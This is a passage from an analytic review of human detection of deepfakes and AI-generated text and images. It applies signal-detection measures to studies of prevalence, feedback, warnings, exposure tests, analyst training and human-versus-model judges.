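Josephs and colleagues tested whether people miss more deepfakes under conditions closer to ordinary browsing. Participants watched silent clips of one person's face, up to 12 seconds long, and called each one real or fake. In the baseline condition, half of the clips were fake, people could take as long as they liked, and they learned after every answer whether they were right. In each of four other conditions, the researchers changed one thing: they reduced the share of fakes to 20%, showed only two seconds of each clip, made participants count odd digits at the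 same time, or compressed the video until it was blurry.

| Condition | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73% | 28% | 1.29 | −0.01 |
| 20% fakes | 55% | 16% | 1.19 | 0.48 |
| Two seconds | 65% | 28% | 1.04 | 0.11 |
| Counting digits | 67% | 31% | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| Blurry video | 66% | 40% | 0.65 | −0.08 |

The paper reports a d' of 4.57 for blurry video, which is almost certainly a misprint, so the table gives the value implied by the two rates.

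Making fakes rarer reduced the hit rate more than any other change, but it was the only change that did not significantly reduce sensitivity. People missed 45% of the fakes when 20% of the clips were fake, compared with 27% when half were, mainly because they wanted more evidence before answering "fake". In a paired test, the d' values for these two conditions would correspond to accuracies of 80% and 82%. Hit rates for short and blurry clips were almost the same, even though blurring reduced sensitivity much more.

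Participants were still less cautious than the formula's optimum. With a d' of 1.19 and 20% fakes, the best criterion is 1.16, so their shift to 0.48 was a little less than half of what was needed. At the optimum, they would have caught only 28% of the fakes, with a false-alarm rate of 4% and an accuracy of about 83%. Their actual rates imply an accuracy of 78%, which is higher than the 73% at baseline but lower than the 80% they would have scored by calling every clip real. Even with their greater caution, only 46% of their "fake" verdicts would have been right.

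In another version of the experiment, a computer model exaggerated the flaws in the fakes so that the faces rippled and warped. Sensitivity rose to between 3 and 4, and reducing the share of fakes to 20% hardly changed the hit rate (95.1% at baseline and 94.9% with fewer fakes). The formula predicts roughly this result, because dividing by a large d' means the line should move only slightly. The effect of prevalence should therefore be greatest for AI items that people find hard to recognise.

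Josephs and colleagues report 900 participants, 180 in each of the five conditions, but their statistical tests imply about 89 per condition, and they report recruiting 913 people for both versions of the experiment together. The 180 probably includes the people who saw the exaggerated fakes. The shift in the criterion is large enough (t = 11.0) that the conclusion holds either way, but the smaller groups make it harder to rule out a modest loss of sensitivity. The preprint, *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence* (Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, 2023), attributes the large shift to the two-second clips and the small one to the rarer fakes. The published paper reverses these labels, and the reversed labels match its table of results.

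The paper concludes that earlier studies overestimated how well people detect deepfakes. The effect of prevalence supports this conclusion for the hit rate but not for sensitivity. Deepfakes may also make up much less than 20% of what most people see, so an experiment with 20% prevalence cannot show how many they would miss if fakes were rare.

### Political speeches at 20% and 80%

A later study by Matthew Groh, who led the experiments with paired and single deepfakes, seems to contradict this result. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants. Most of the material was short speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fabricated. Depending on the experiment, people read a transcript, heard the audio, or watched the video with or without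 sound.

In the third experiment, 1,006 participants each judged 20 speeches, of which either four or sixteen were fabricated. The researchers did not tell them the share, and revealed which speeches were real only at the end. The share of fabricated speeches had no statistically significant effect on overall accuracy.

The share of fabricated speeches did have an effect when results for real and fabricated speeches are analysed separately. When 80% of the speeches were fabricated, people were 7.2 percentage points better at recognising real speeches and 5.8 points worse at recognising fabricated ones than when 20% were. They therefore answered "fake" less often to both kinds of speech when fakes were more common, which is the opposite of what Josephs and colleagues found and of what people should do according to the formula. At the accuracy levels in this experiment, which ranged from 58%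 for transcripts to 74% for video with sound, the change corresponds to a shift in the criterion of only about 0.2.

Both studies are consistent with unchanged sensitivity. Josephs and colleagues found no significant change in d'. In the speech experiment, the gain on real items and the loss on fabricated ones nearly cancel out if both kinds count equally, which suggests that people's ability to separate them stayed about the same. The apparent conflict comes partly from comparing a hit rate with overall accuracy, which can hide a shift in the criterion. But the criterion did move in opposite directions in the two studies, which needs an explanation.

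### How feedback changes the direction

Groh and colleagues suggest that people avoid answering "fake" too often because they do not expect most speeches to be fake. The difference in feedback between the two studies offers a more general explanation. People who watched deepfakes could learn from their mistakes that fakes were rare, whereas people who judged speeches had no such information.

Lyu and colleagues showed that feedback can reverse the effect of prevalence on the same judges. Participants saw dots whose colours ranged from blue to purple and said whether each was blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range, but after 200 dots the share fell to 10% without warning. Participants then became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue if they received feedback on every answer, and more willing if they received none. Their sensitivity remained largely unchanged.

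The researchers explain this by saying that people monitor whatever information they have. With feedback, people notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they answer "blue" less often. Without it, they notice only that they are pressing the "blue" key less, suspect that they have become too strict, and start answering "blue" more often. For the speeches, this would mean that people who had called many of them fake began to doubt their own judgment and were more inclined to call the next one real.

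The reversal is less reliable than the usual effect. In a second experiment, which used shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, people who had already done the task with feedback showed no reversal when the feedback stopped. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) had 803 people judge whether pictures of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Melanomas made up either 50% or 20% of the pictures, the same shares as in the deepfake experiment. With feedback, people were more cautious when melanomas were rare. Without it, the average criterion was 0.34 at 50% prevalence and 0.31 at 20%, a difference that was not significant. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, by Caruso and colleagues, tested experts and novices on pictures of cancerous and normal blood cells. Both groups became more cautious at low prevalence with feedback but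 did not change significantly without it.

Feedback is therefore a plausible reason for the difference between the deepfake and speech studies, but the studies also differed in material, number of items and range of prevalence. An experiment that used the same AI items at two prevalences, with and without feedback, would test whether feedback explains the difference.

Outside a test, people seldom find out whether something they read or watched was made by AI. The large shift in the deepfake experiment may therefore overstate how much people adjust to rare AI items in daily life. If they don't adjust, they will catch more of the AI items but also suspect many human ones.

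### Asking what comes to mind

The fifth speech experiment changed the question instead of the share of fabricated speeches. Groh and colleagues showed 200 people ten speeches each, half of them fabricated on average, and asked what came to mind. Participants had to write at least 50 characters, and the instructions did not mention fakes. Three of the authors then marked the answers that expressed suspicion that the speech was fabricated, and the majority decided.

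| Material | Suspicion of fabricated speeches | Suspicion of real speeches | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video with sound | 32.4% | 6% | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Audio | 13.0% | 8.6% | 0.24 | 1.25 |
| Transcript | 7.3% | 4.8% | 0.21 | 1.56 |

When the researchers had asked directly whether speeches were real or fake, people were right about 74% of the time for video with sound, which would correspond to a d' of about 1.3 if they leaned toward neither answer. The open question gave a d' of 1.10, which is not much lower, yet two-thirds of the fabricated videos drew no suspicion. The two results differ mostly in the criterion. People who do not know that a study is about fakes may need a much stronger reason to say that a video might be fake.

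The high criterion partly reflects how the coders classified the answers. Two coders found suspicion in 11% of the answers and the third in 22%, and a stricter or looser coding rule would have moved the hit and false-alarm rates in the same direction. Some participants may also have had doubts that they did not write down.

The researchers also showed participants an obvious deepfake, in which a man's face and glasses transform, either before the speeches or at the end. Seeing it first raised suspicion of real speeches by 6.3 points and of fabricated speeches by 7.4 points, although the second increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Because both rates rose by similar amounts, the early deepfake seems to have lowered people's criterion for suspecting a speech without making them better at telling real speeches from fabricated ones.

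### Why pairs cannot show these effects

Every pair in a forced-choice test contains one AI item and one human item, so the prevalence is always one half. The judge knows this, so being told how common AI is elsewhere gives no reason to prefer one item over the other. In the derivation of c*, the starting odds came from p, but in a pair the judge chooses between "the left item is AI" and "the right item is AI". If the researcher randomises the positions, the starting odds are always even.

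A forced-choice test therefore can't show whether people would miss AI items because they are rare, or how far to trust an "AI" verdict on a single item. In pairs, 76% accuracy means that 76% of the items the judge picks as AI really are AI. This is a kind of predictive value, but it applies only when exactly one of two items is AI. Calculating the predictive value for single items requires a hit rate, a false-alarm rate and an estimate of the prevalence, none of which can be worked out from accuracy in pairs.

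To explore what might happen, researchers can still take d' from a forced-choice test, assume a criterion, calculate the hit and false-alarm rates, and combine these rates with several possible values of p. But the result depends on the assumed criterion, so a single-item test at a realistic prevalence is better evidence of what people would do.

### Choosing and disclosing the share

To measure sensitivity, equal numbers of AI and human items are usually a good choice. The estimate of d' depends on both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so too few items of either kind make it imprecise. For the imaginary judge answering 200 items, the margin of error for d' (at 95% confidence) is about 0.4 with 100 AI items and 0.6 with 20. At 1% prevalence, only two of the 200 items would be AI, and the judge would need to see 10,000 items to see 100 AI ones.

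To predict how many AI items people will catch in a particular setting, a test should use a share of AI items as close as possible to the prevalence there. The 73% hit rate from the balanced deepfake test would have been a poor forecast even for the same kinds of clips at 20% prevalence. When AI items are too rare for a close match to be practical, researchers can spread them over many judges, each of whom sees only a few. Comparing two or three shares, with different judges for each, would show how much the hit rate depends on the share.

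Researchers then have to decide what to tell the judges about the share. In the first speech experiment, the researchers told participants that half of the items were fake, which gives everyone the same expectation and makes their criteria easier to compare. Leaving the share unstated is closer to ordinary life, but each judge will guess a different share. To study expectations alone, researchers can keep the real share fixed and change the stated one, as *Represented but misread* did with AI judges.

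Judges who know the exact number of AI items might also use it to work out the last few answers. A judge who knows that 10 of 20 items are AI, and has already labeled 10 as AI, has a reason to label the rest human. Researchers can remove this clue by choosing the origin of each item at random and telling judges only the average share.

Practice items with feedback should contain the same share of AI items as the test itself. Wolfe found that when people got feedback on a set of pictures, they were more cautious in the next set if the first had few melanomas and less cautious if it had many. The effect was as strong in the second half of the next set as in the first half, and the delay between the two sets made no significant difference. A balanced practice session before a test with 5% AI items may therefore make participants more willing to label items as AI during the test.

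A paper should state how many AI and human items each judge saw, what the judges knew or were likely to assume about the share of AI items, and whether they received feedback, including during practice. It should also report the hit and false-alarm rates, because overall accuracy can change with the share of AI items even when those rates stay the same. If the share was not one half, readers also need the accuracy a judge would have achieved by always choosing the more common type of item.

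Anyone who uses the results to say how far people can trust an "AI" verdict should calculate the predictive value at several plausible prevalences and state that the calculation assumes a constant criterion. In the deepfake experiment, that assumption made the estimate too low. At 20% prevalence, the rates from the balanced test give a predictive value of 39% for "fake" verdicts, while the rates people actually produced give 46%.

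## What judges are told, and tests without warning

A researcher can tell judges nothing about AI, warn them that some items may be AI-generated, tell them the exact share, or train them beforehand. This choice can affect whether judges think about AI at all, how much evidence they need before answering "AI", and how well they tell AI items from human ones (their sensitivity). A change in any of these can raise the number of AI items they catch, but only higher sensitivity means they have become better at detection.

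### From no instruction to training

This table lists the instructions in order of how much help they give:

| What judges hear | What it should mainly change | How the data would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Nothing, so few judges consider the question | Few suspicions about either AI or human items |
| AI items may be present | Attention rises and the criterion falls | Hits and false alarms both rise |
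| The share of AI items | The criterion moves towards the best one for that share | Hits and false alarms move together, and d' stays the same |
| A list of clues | The criterion falls, and sensitivity rises or falls if the clues are good or misleading | More "AI" answers, with d' higher, lower or unchanged |
| Training with examples and feedback | Sensitivity rises | d' and the AUC rise |

Inattention can look like low sensitivity. Suppose the imaginary judge examines only half of the items and answers "human" to the rest. The hit rate falls from 50% to 25% and the false-alarm rate from 16% to 8%, so the usual formula gives a d' of 0.7 instead of 1. A warning that made the judge examine every item would bring the measured d' back to 1 without improving the judge's ability to tell AI output from human output. Distraction and brief viewing lowered d' in the deepfake experiment by Josephs and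 colleagues, perhaps for a similar reason.

*Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,438 judgements of news passages from 504 people. Judgements that took 34 seconds or less were right about the passage's origin 47.8% of the time, compared with 56.4% for slower ones. The difference fits the idea that attention matters, but people chose their own speed, so the slower judges may have differed in other ways.

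### A model of noticing

In an exposure test, a person has to consider whether an item might be AI, conclude that it is, and then tell someone. A simple model multiplies the chances of these steps:

noticing rate = chance of considering the question × hit rate × chance of reporting the suspicion

If the imaginary judge considers whether an item came from an AI for 10% of items, correctly suspects half of the AI items considered, and reports every suspicion, the noticing rate is 0.10 × 0.50 × 1 = 5%. The same judge would pick out the AI item in 76% of pairs. If the judge reported only one suspicion in five, the noticing rate would be 1%. Judges may therefore be able to tell AI items from human ones even if nobody notices the AI items in an unannounced test.

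The model also works for human items, with the false-alarm rate in place of the hit rate, so the imaginary judge would suspect 0.10 × 0.16 = 1.6% of them. Dividing 5% by 1.6% gives about 3, the same ratio as when the judge examines everything, because the chances of considering and reporting cancel out. The ratio is therefore more informative than either rate alone. The usual formula for d' would give only 0.5 for these two rates, because it treats items the judge never thought about as items the judge examined and accepted.

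The ratio stays the same only if people are as likely to wonder whether AI made a human item as an AI item. A hand with six fingers may itself make someone think of AI. If so, the most flawed items will make up much of what people notice.

### What people say before and after a direct question

*Avatars versus the people* (Nasser Oesterreich, Fysh and Bindemann, 2025) measured both noticing and detection in the same people. The researchers photographed 40 people and made avatars from 3D scans of their heads. The avatars did not come from generative AI, but the same design would work with AI images. Fifty participants first rated how realistic each face looked, without knowing that some were avatars. They were then asked what they thought of the faces and whether they had noticed anything unusual. Only 28% mentioned avatars or anything similar. When told that some faces had been avatars and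 asked whether they had noticed, 84% said yes.

The same participants then classified 87.4% of the sharp images correctly when shown them singly and 94.1% when shown an avatar beside a photograph of the same person (the √2 formula predicts 95% for pairs). An exposure test that stopped at the open questions would have suggested that most people could not tell avatars from photographs, when they could do so easily.

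The 84% may exaggerate how many people had noticed, since the question gave away the answer. Two further experiments by Nasser Oesterreich and colleagues show how large this problem can be. Some participants saw only avatars and others saw only photographs, in groups of 25 in one experiment and 30 in the other. The d' and c values here treat each participant's answer as a single judgement:

| Experiment and question | Avatar group reporting avatars | Photograph group reporting avatars | d' | c |
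|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: open questions, asked four times | 52% | 16% | 1.04 | 0.47 |
| First: "Did you notice any avatars?" | 76% | 48% | 0.76 | −0.33 |
| Second: open questions, asked once | 37% | 7% | 1.16 | 0.92 |
| Second: "Which group do you think you were in?" | 77% | 13% | 1.84 | 0.19 |

In the first experiment, nearly half of the people who had seen only photographs said they had noticed avatars. The direct question moved the criterion by 0.8 but did not raise d'. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants that half of them had seen avatars and half photographs, and far fewer people in the photograph group answered "avatar". The groups were too small to estimate d' precisely, but the comparison suggests that a direct question should make "no" as acceptable an answer as "yes".

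People may also have suspicions that they don't mention. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, describe a way to estimate suspicion from people's impressions of a sender. If readers think there is a probability p that AI wrote a message, their impression should be a weighted average of the impressions they would form if they knew its origin. Rearranging gives

p = (human − unlabelled) / (human − AI)

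Each word stands for the average rating of senders whose messages carry that description. For example, if senders score 6 when readers know a person wrote the message, 4 when they know AI wrote it, and 5.5 when they don't know which did, the implied suspicion is (6 − 5.5)/(6 − 4) = 25%.

In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, the implied suspicion of unlabelled messages was close to zero, although 46% of the 647 participants said they had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. Another group, who read that the sender might have used AI, also formed impressions that the researchers considered too positive. The emails were imaginary, so people might be more suspicious when a real decision depends on the message.

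People may be even less likely to wonder whether an image is AI-generated when they are browsing quickly. Several teenagers interviewed for *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing* said that AI images were hard to recognise when they scrolled fast. One 16-year-old said that someone who wasn't paying attention could easily accept such an image as fact and move on.

### Exams, a forum and a helpline

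The markers in the University of Reading study flagged only 6% of the AI scripts, although their department had advised them to watch for answers that seemed too good to be true, covered material outside the course or cited references that did not support their claims. Scarfe and colleagues report that some markers ran exam questions through ChatGPT to compare its answers with ones they suspected.

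If the markers had the imaginary judge's hit rate of 50%, their chance of considering whether a script was AI-written, multiplied by their chance of reporting a suspicion, must be about 13%. They might have considered AI every time but reported only one suspicion in eight, perhaps because they did not want to accuse an innocent student. Or they might have considered it for one script in eight and reported every suspicion. Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, note that such reports depend on what people notice, remember and are willing to say. The number of flagged scripts does not show how often markers considered AI or how often they kept a suspicion to themselves.

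The grades gave some indication of which scripts were AI. Only 16% of the students' scripts earned a higher grade than the median AI script in the same module. Flagging every script above that median would therefore have caught roughly half of the AI scripts and 16% of the students', the same rates as the imaginary judge. High grades are no basis for accusing students of using AI, but the markers clearly responded differently to the AI scripts even though they rarely suspected them. The true difference may have been larger, because Scarfe and colleagues think some of the students probably used AI too.

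People noticed AI even less often in a forum experiment. Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post 1,783 comments over about four months on r/ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit where people invite others to change their minds, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. In a draft paper, the researchers wrote that users never raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. But users may have had suspicions without voicing them. It would also help to know how often they accused human commenters of being AI, because if they almost never did, their silence about the AI accounts is weak evidence of whether they could recognise them.

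A helpline study provides the kind of false-alarm rate that both of these studies lack. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) examined 75,777 WhatsApp conversations between human counsellors and clients of a crisis helpline in India. Clients suspected AI in 1.5% of the conversations, often after counsellors repeated themselves, gave impersonal replies or did not answer a question directly.

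The share of conversations in which clients suspected their counsellor of being an AI rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. All the counsellors were human throughout, so clients had most likely begun to consider the question more often or needed less evidence to become suspicious. An AI counsellor that drew suspicion in 2.6% of its conversations would have seemed easy to detect when compared with the human rate for June, but no different from a person when compared with the rate for March.

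These rates are approximate because a language model searched the conversations for signs of suspicion. Some clients may also have been reacting to the automated messages at the start of many chats. Shah and colleagues also cannot rule out that a few counsellors secretly used AI.

### One deepfake among five videos

Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, compared people who had received a warning with people who had not. They showed 1,080 adults in the United Kingdom five videos of the actor Tom Cruise. Without a warning, one group saw five genuine videos, and another saw four genuine ones and a deepfake. Afterwards, 34.1% of the people who had seen only genuine videos said they had noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 32.9% of those who had seen the deepfake.

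The result rules out that many viewers noticed the deepfake, but not that a few did. If 5% had noticed it, as the imaginary judge would, about a third of them would have reported something odd even without it. The expected difference between the groups would then be only about 3 percentage points, and the study's margin of error was about 7 points in either direction. When Lewis and colleagues asked which video had seemed odd, viewers in both groups most often chose the same genuine one, and the deepfake came second in the group that saw it.

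A third group watched the same videos as the second, but was first told that at least one of them was a deepfake. Participants then marked every video they believed to be fake, and 78.4% either missed the deepfake or also marked a genuine video. The warning may have helped more than this figure suggests, because success required judging every video correctly.

People could mark several of the five videos, but the 45% who did so failed automatically. Each of the other 55% had a 20% chance of picking the deepfake by guessing, so guessing would have given the whole group a success rate of 11%. That figure, rather than 20%, is the right benchmark for the group's actual success rate of 21.6%.

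Among those who marked a single video, 39.3% chose the deepfake, almost twice the 20% expected by chance. For a choice among five items, this corresponds to a d' of about 0.7, equivalent to 69% accuracy in pairs. The estimate is rough because these people chose how many videos to mark, and it applies to only one deepfake, made by a professional visual-effects artist.

The imaginary judge would do little better than the group as a whole. Judging each video separately, this judge would have a probability of 0.50 × 0.84⁴, or 25%, of calling the deepfake fake and all four others genuine. The judge would therefore fail 75% of the time, even though the same judge could get 76% of pairs right.

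### A question that comes too late

In their study of online groups, Yan and colleagues did not mention that a teammate might be AI until the ten-minute chat was over. Their question then made every participant consider the possibility, but participants had to answer from memory of a conversation in which they had been concentrating on something else. This may partly explain why the participants' d' was only 0.12.

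Before choosing a label, participants rated how human each teammate seemed on a seven-point scale. AI teammates averaged 5.10 and human teammates 5.40, a small but statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). Participants may have sensed a difference even though they could not label teammates correctly. Alternatively, they may have rated disagreeable teammates as less human, since the researchers had instructed about half of the AI teammates to be contrary.

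Participants were also more likely to suspect teammates who replied quickly, although slower replies were a sign of AI across the study as a whole, after accounting for other features of the messages. Warning a random half of the participants before the chat would show whether people find better clues when they know to look for them.

### The cost of a warning

A warning that lowers the criterion will also make people suspect more human items. Suppose it moves the imaginary judge's criterion from 0.5 to 0. Among 1,000 items, 100 of them AI, the judge catches 69 AI items instead of 50 but wrongly labels 278 human items as AI instead of 144. The share of "AI" verdicts that are right falls from 26% to 20%.

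According to a review by Lewis and colleagues, Ternovski and colleagues found that a general warning about deepfakes made people more likely to disbelieve videos, whether or not they were fake. Seeing an obvious deepfake first had a similar effect in the speech experiment by Groh and colleagues. The 45% of people who marked more than one video after the warning about Tom Cruise must have suspected a genuine video, although the words "at least one" may have encouraged them to do so.

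General awareness of fakes may have a similar effect. Loth and colleagues found that people more familiar with fake news tended to suspect machine authorship more (a correlation of 0.20) but were hardly any more accurate. In the videos experiment, people who already knew about deepfakes were 14 percentage points more likely to report something odd even when every video was genuine.

False suspicion can harm innocent people. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), it is mainly when readers believe a setting contains both AI and non-AI material that they trust the AI-written material less. Amazon's bookshop is one such setting, because readers can suspect any title and an author has no reliable way to prove a book is human work. At the helpline, 250 of the 1,157 suspicious clients said explicitly that they did not want to talk to AI, although they were all talking to people. Most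 clients dropped the subject after counsellors reassured them.

### Training intelligence analysts

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* tested whether training could make people better at telling AI images from real ones without making them more suspicious of the real ones. Thirty-two US government analysts judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute presentation and judged another 40. The presenter used 50 AI images and seven real ones to explain signs such as malformed hands, plastic-looking skin, impossible shadows and objects that could not work. Half the analysts saw one set of images before the training and the other set afterwards, and the rest saw the sets in the opposite order.

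After the training, d' was 0.36 higher (p = 0.003). The criterion was 0.12 lower, a slight move towards answering "AI", but not a significant one (p = 0.23). With only 32 analysts, the true shift could have been as large as about 0.3, so the study does not show that the criterion stayed the same.

These two changes imply that the analysts caught more AI images and their false alarms fell only slightly. Yet the paper attributes a 9-point rise in accuracy to the training and says a 14-point improvement on real images drove it. Those figures come from subtracting one group's before-and-after change from the other's. Both groups had the training, so the subtraction cancels its effect, and the resulting figures reflect how much easier one set of images was than the other.

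Averaging the two groups' changes, instead of subtracting one from the other, gives an accuracy gain of about 5.5 points. The gain was about 8 points for AI images and 3 for real ones, consistent with the changes in d' and c. The data therefore support an increase in sensitivity, but not the claim that most of the benefit came from recognising real images. Some of the increase could be due to practice, since no group judged both sets without training.

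Earlier training studies had mixed results. *What you see is not what you get anymore* describes one in which accuracy at classifying faces rose from 48.2% to 59% after people saw examples of flaws in AI images. Training by Chen and colleagues, cited in the analysts' study, raised accuracy on AI faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5, so participants became more suspicious as well as more skilled. Another study cited there found no significant benefit from written checklists without examples or feedback.

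### Many items from one source

People often see several items from the same source, such as posts from one account or messages from one teammate. Each item may contain only a little evidence, but the evidence adds up.

Suppose someone adds up the evidence from n items, all from the same source. The total has a mean of n × d' if the source is AI and 0 if it is human. If the items are independent, the variances also add up, so the total has a variance of n and a standard deviation of √n. Sensitivity to the source is therefore

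n × d' / √n = √n × d'

An unbiased judge with a d' of 0.2 would classify only 54% of single posts correctly, but could do much better with whole accounts:

| Posts from the account | Combined d' | Accuracy for the account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 54% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 58% |
| 25 | 1.0 | 69% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 84% |
| 400 | 4.0 | 98% |

Posts from one person are rarely independent, however. Someone who writes stiffly in one post will probably do so in the next, and reading more of that person's posts will not make them seem less like a machine. If the evidence from any two posts by the same source has a correlation of r, the combined sensitivity is

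d' × √(n / [1 + (n − 1)r])

This can never exceed d'/√r, however many posts there are. For a d' of 0.2 and a correlation of just 0.05, the limit is 0.9, which corresponds to 67% accuracy in judging an account. The gain from more posts therefore depends on whether they provide new evidence or repeat the same habits.

In the chat study, the classifier that Yan and colleagues trained on the chat logs had a d' of about 3. It picked out the one AI teammate in 95.3% of groups, whereas guessing would have succeeded in a third. Each teammate had sent about ten messages on average, so if the messages were independent, a d' of roughly 1 per message would be enough to produce this result. Even these short conversations therefore contained enough evidence to identify the AI, and their length does not explain the participants' low d'.

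The chance of noticing can also grow with the number of items. If the imaginary judge has a 5% chance of noticing each AI item, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one in 14 is about 51%. The same judge would suspect at least one of 14 human items about 20% of the time. In the first of the two separate-group experiments with faces, participants answered the open questions after every ten images. In the avatar group, the share who had mentioned avatars at least once rose from 20% after the first ten images to 52% after all 40. In the photograph group, it rose from 0% to 16%. The increase in the avatar group was partly due to the order of the images, since the most realistic avatars came first.

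Researchers who test only single posts should therefore not claim that an account would pass as human. To support that claim, they should show judges several items from each source and report how many the judges saw.

### Running an exposure test

An exposure test needs a task that makes people pay attention to the material without making them wonder who or what produced it. Participants might mark essays, rate faces or solve a problem with teammates. Researchers randomly assign people to see either AI items or matched human ones, and otherwise treat both groups the same. The human-only group shows how often people suspect AI when there isn't any. If each participant saw one item and the true noticing rates were the imaginary judge's 5% and 1.6%, researchers would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

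The questions should start open and become more direct. Researchers can first ask what people thought of the material, then whether anything seemed unusual, and only then whether they suspected AI. Anyone who says yes should be asked which item made them suspicious, why, and whether they suspected AI before the question mentioned it. Once a question has mentioned AI, participants should not be able to change their earlier answers. Researchers should decide in advance what counts as suspicion, and the people who classify the open answers should not know which group each answer came from.

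After these questions, the same participants can take a forced-choice test with new items from the same sources. If few people noticed the AI items but most do well with pairs, the low noticing rate is mainly due to people not considering the question or not reporting a suspicion. If they also do badly with pairs, the low noticing rate is at least partly due to low sensitivity.

Getting consent is difficult because telling people that they may encounter AI would turn the exposure test into a test with a warning. Researchers can instead ask for consent to a study whose full purpose they will explain afterwards. Yan and colleagues obtained consent before the chats and told participants about the AI teammates at the end. Lewis and colleagues told everyone who had seen the deepfake which video it was. Without that disclosure, people might go on believing it. Participants should also be able to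 withdraw their data once they know the real purpose.

Researchers sometimes run field studies without consent. The head of the University of Reading's ethics committee classed the exam study as quality assurance, so it did not need a research ethics review. Senior staff approved it, and the researchers hired extra markers to cover the added work. They later explained the study to the markers, who were supportive.

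The Zurich researchers said a university ethics committee had approved their experiment, but they had not asked the forum's users or moderators. They later acknowledged, in comments quoted by Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, that some people might feel uncomfortable about the lack of prior consent. They argued that the work could help communities protect themselves from malicious AI. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the university said the results would not be published.

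Researchers should run the AI and human-only groups at the same time, because participants who learn the study's purpose may tell others, and public suspicion can change quickly anyway. At the Indian helpline, the rate at which clients suspected human counsellors more than tripled in nine months, so a control group from the previous year could give the wrong baseline.

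## Choosing the judges, and comparing people with machines

The score in a detection test depends on the judges as well as the material. A poor score may mean that the material lacks the information needed to tell AI output from human output (a failure of encoding), or that the judges didn't use information that was there (a failure of readout). To find out which, researchers have to give the same items to other judges, possibly including machines.

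### Missing information and unused information

Zhao and colleagues designed their experiment around this distinction. Each person judged only one pair of answers, so nobody could improve with practice. GPT-4 wrote the AI answer in 119 pairs and GPT-5 in 120. Sixteen people judged each pair, four for every combination of answer order and question (find the AI answer, or find the human one). Each model then judged the pairs containing its own answers, under the same conditions and the same number of times.

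To calculate d', the researchers used z(H) − z(F) but did not divide it by √2, as a forced-choice test requires, so their figures are too high to compare with a d' from single items. Dividing gives these values:

| Judges | AI answers by | Asked to find | Published d' | d' divided by √2 | Accuracy in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | AI answer | 1.36 | 0.96 | 75% |
| People | GPT-4 | Human answer | 1.10 | 0.78 | 71% |
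| People | GPT-5 | AI answer | 0.77 | 0.54 | 65% |
| People | GPT-5 | Human answer | 0.27 | 0.19 | 55% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | AI answer | 0.79 | 0.56 | 65% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Human answer | −1.11 | −0.78 | 29% |

The last column assumes no preference for either position. GPT-4 leaned towards "first", so its actual accuracies were probably a little closer to 50%.

GPT-5 was a much better judge, with published d' values of 2.09 and 2.01, but these don't convert to percentages correct in the same way. Zhao and colleagues calculated d' for each pair from eight judgements per question and then averaged the results. With their correction for perfect scores, a pair that every judge gets right scores only 2.56. GPT-5's averages are so close to that maximum that it must have been right about 90% of the time, whereas the usual formula would give 85%.

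The researchers' classifier, by comparison, classified 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs correctly, equivalent to a d' of about 2. Human judges therefore left most of the evidence in these answers unused. People could have noticed this evidence, because the researchers chose the classifier's twelve features from the reasons that judges had given for their decisions. But the classifier learned from labelled answers to the same eight stories, while each person saw one pair and got no feedback, so its success doesn't show that an ordinary reader could quickly learn to use the evidence.

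Both causes contributed to people's lower scores with GPT-5. The classifier's implied d' fell by about a third, from 3.0 with GPT-4 to 2.0 with GPT-5, so the newer answers contained less evidence. People's d' fell further, by 43% when they looked for the AI answer and by 75% when they looked for the human one. Zhao and colleagues also measured how closely judges' use of the features matched the classifier's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and −1 means judges read every feature the wrong way round. For people looking for the human answer, the match fell from 0.70 with GPT-4 to 0.35 with GPT-5. GPT-5 as judge scored 0.92 on both questions.

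GPT-4's results depended heavily on which answer it was asked to find, apparently because it tended to choose the longer one either way. The AI answers were usually longer, so this helped when it was asked for the AI answer and hurt when it was asked for the human one. People's scores with GPT-5 also differed by ten percentage points between the two questions. A study that asked only for the human answer would have made people look barely better than chance.

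### A ceiling for every observer

A new judge might always do better than the previous ones, but only up to a limit that depends on the total variation distance, T, between AI and human items. T is the largest difference, across all possible categories of items, between the share of AI items in a category and the share of human items in it. For example, if 60% of AI texts and 20% of human texts have no typing errors, T is at least 0.4. T is 0 when the two sources produce every kind of item equally often, and 1 when they never produce the same item.

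Any rule for answering "AI" picks out a category of items, so the hit rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most T. With equal numbers of AI and human items, the best possible accuracy is therefore 50% plus half of T. On the ROC graph, the curve cannot rise above the line H = F + T. The part of the graph above this line is a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 1 − T, which gives

AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − T)²/2 = 1/2 + T − T²/2

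Sadasivan and colleagues applied this bound to AI text in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* (2023). They argued that as language models imitate human writing more closely, T shrinks and even the best detector's performance must approach chance.

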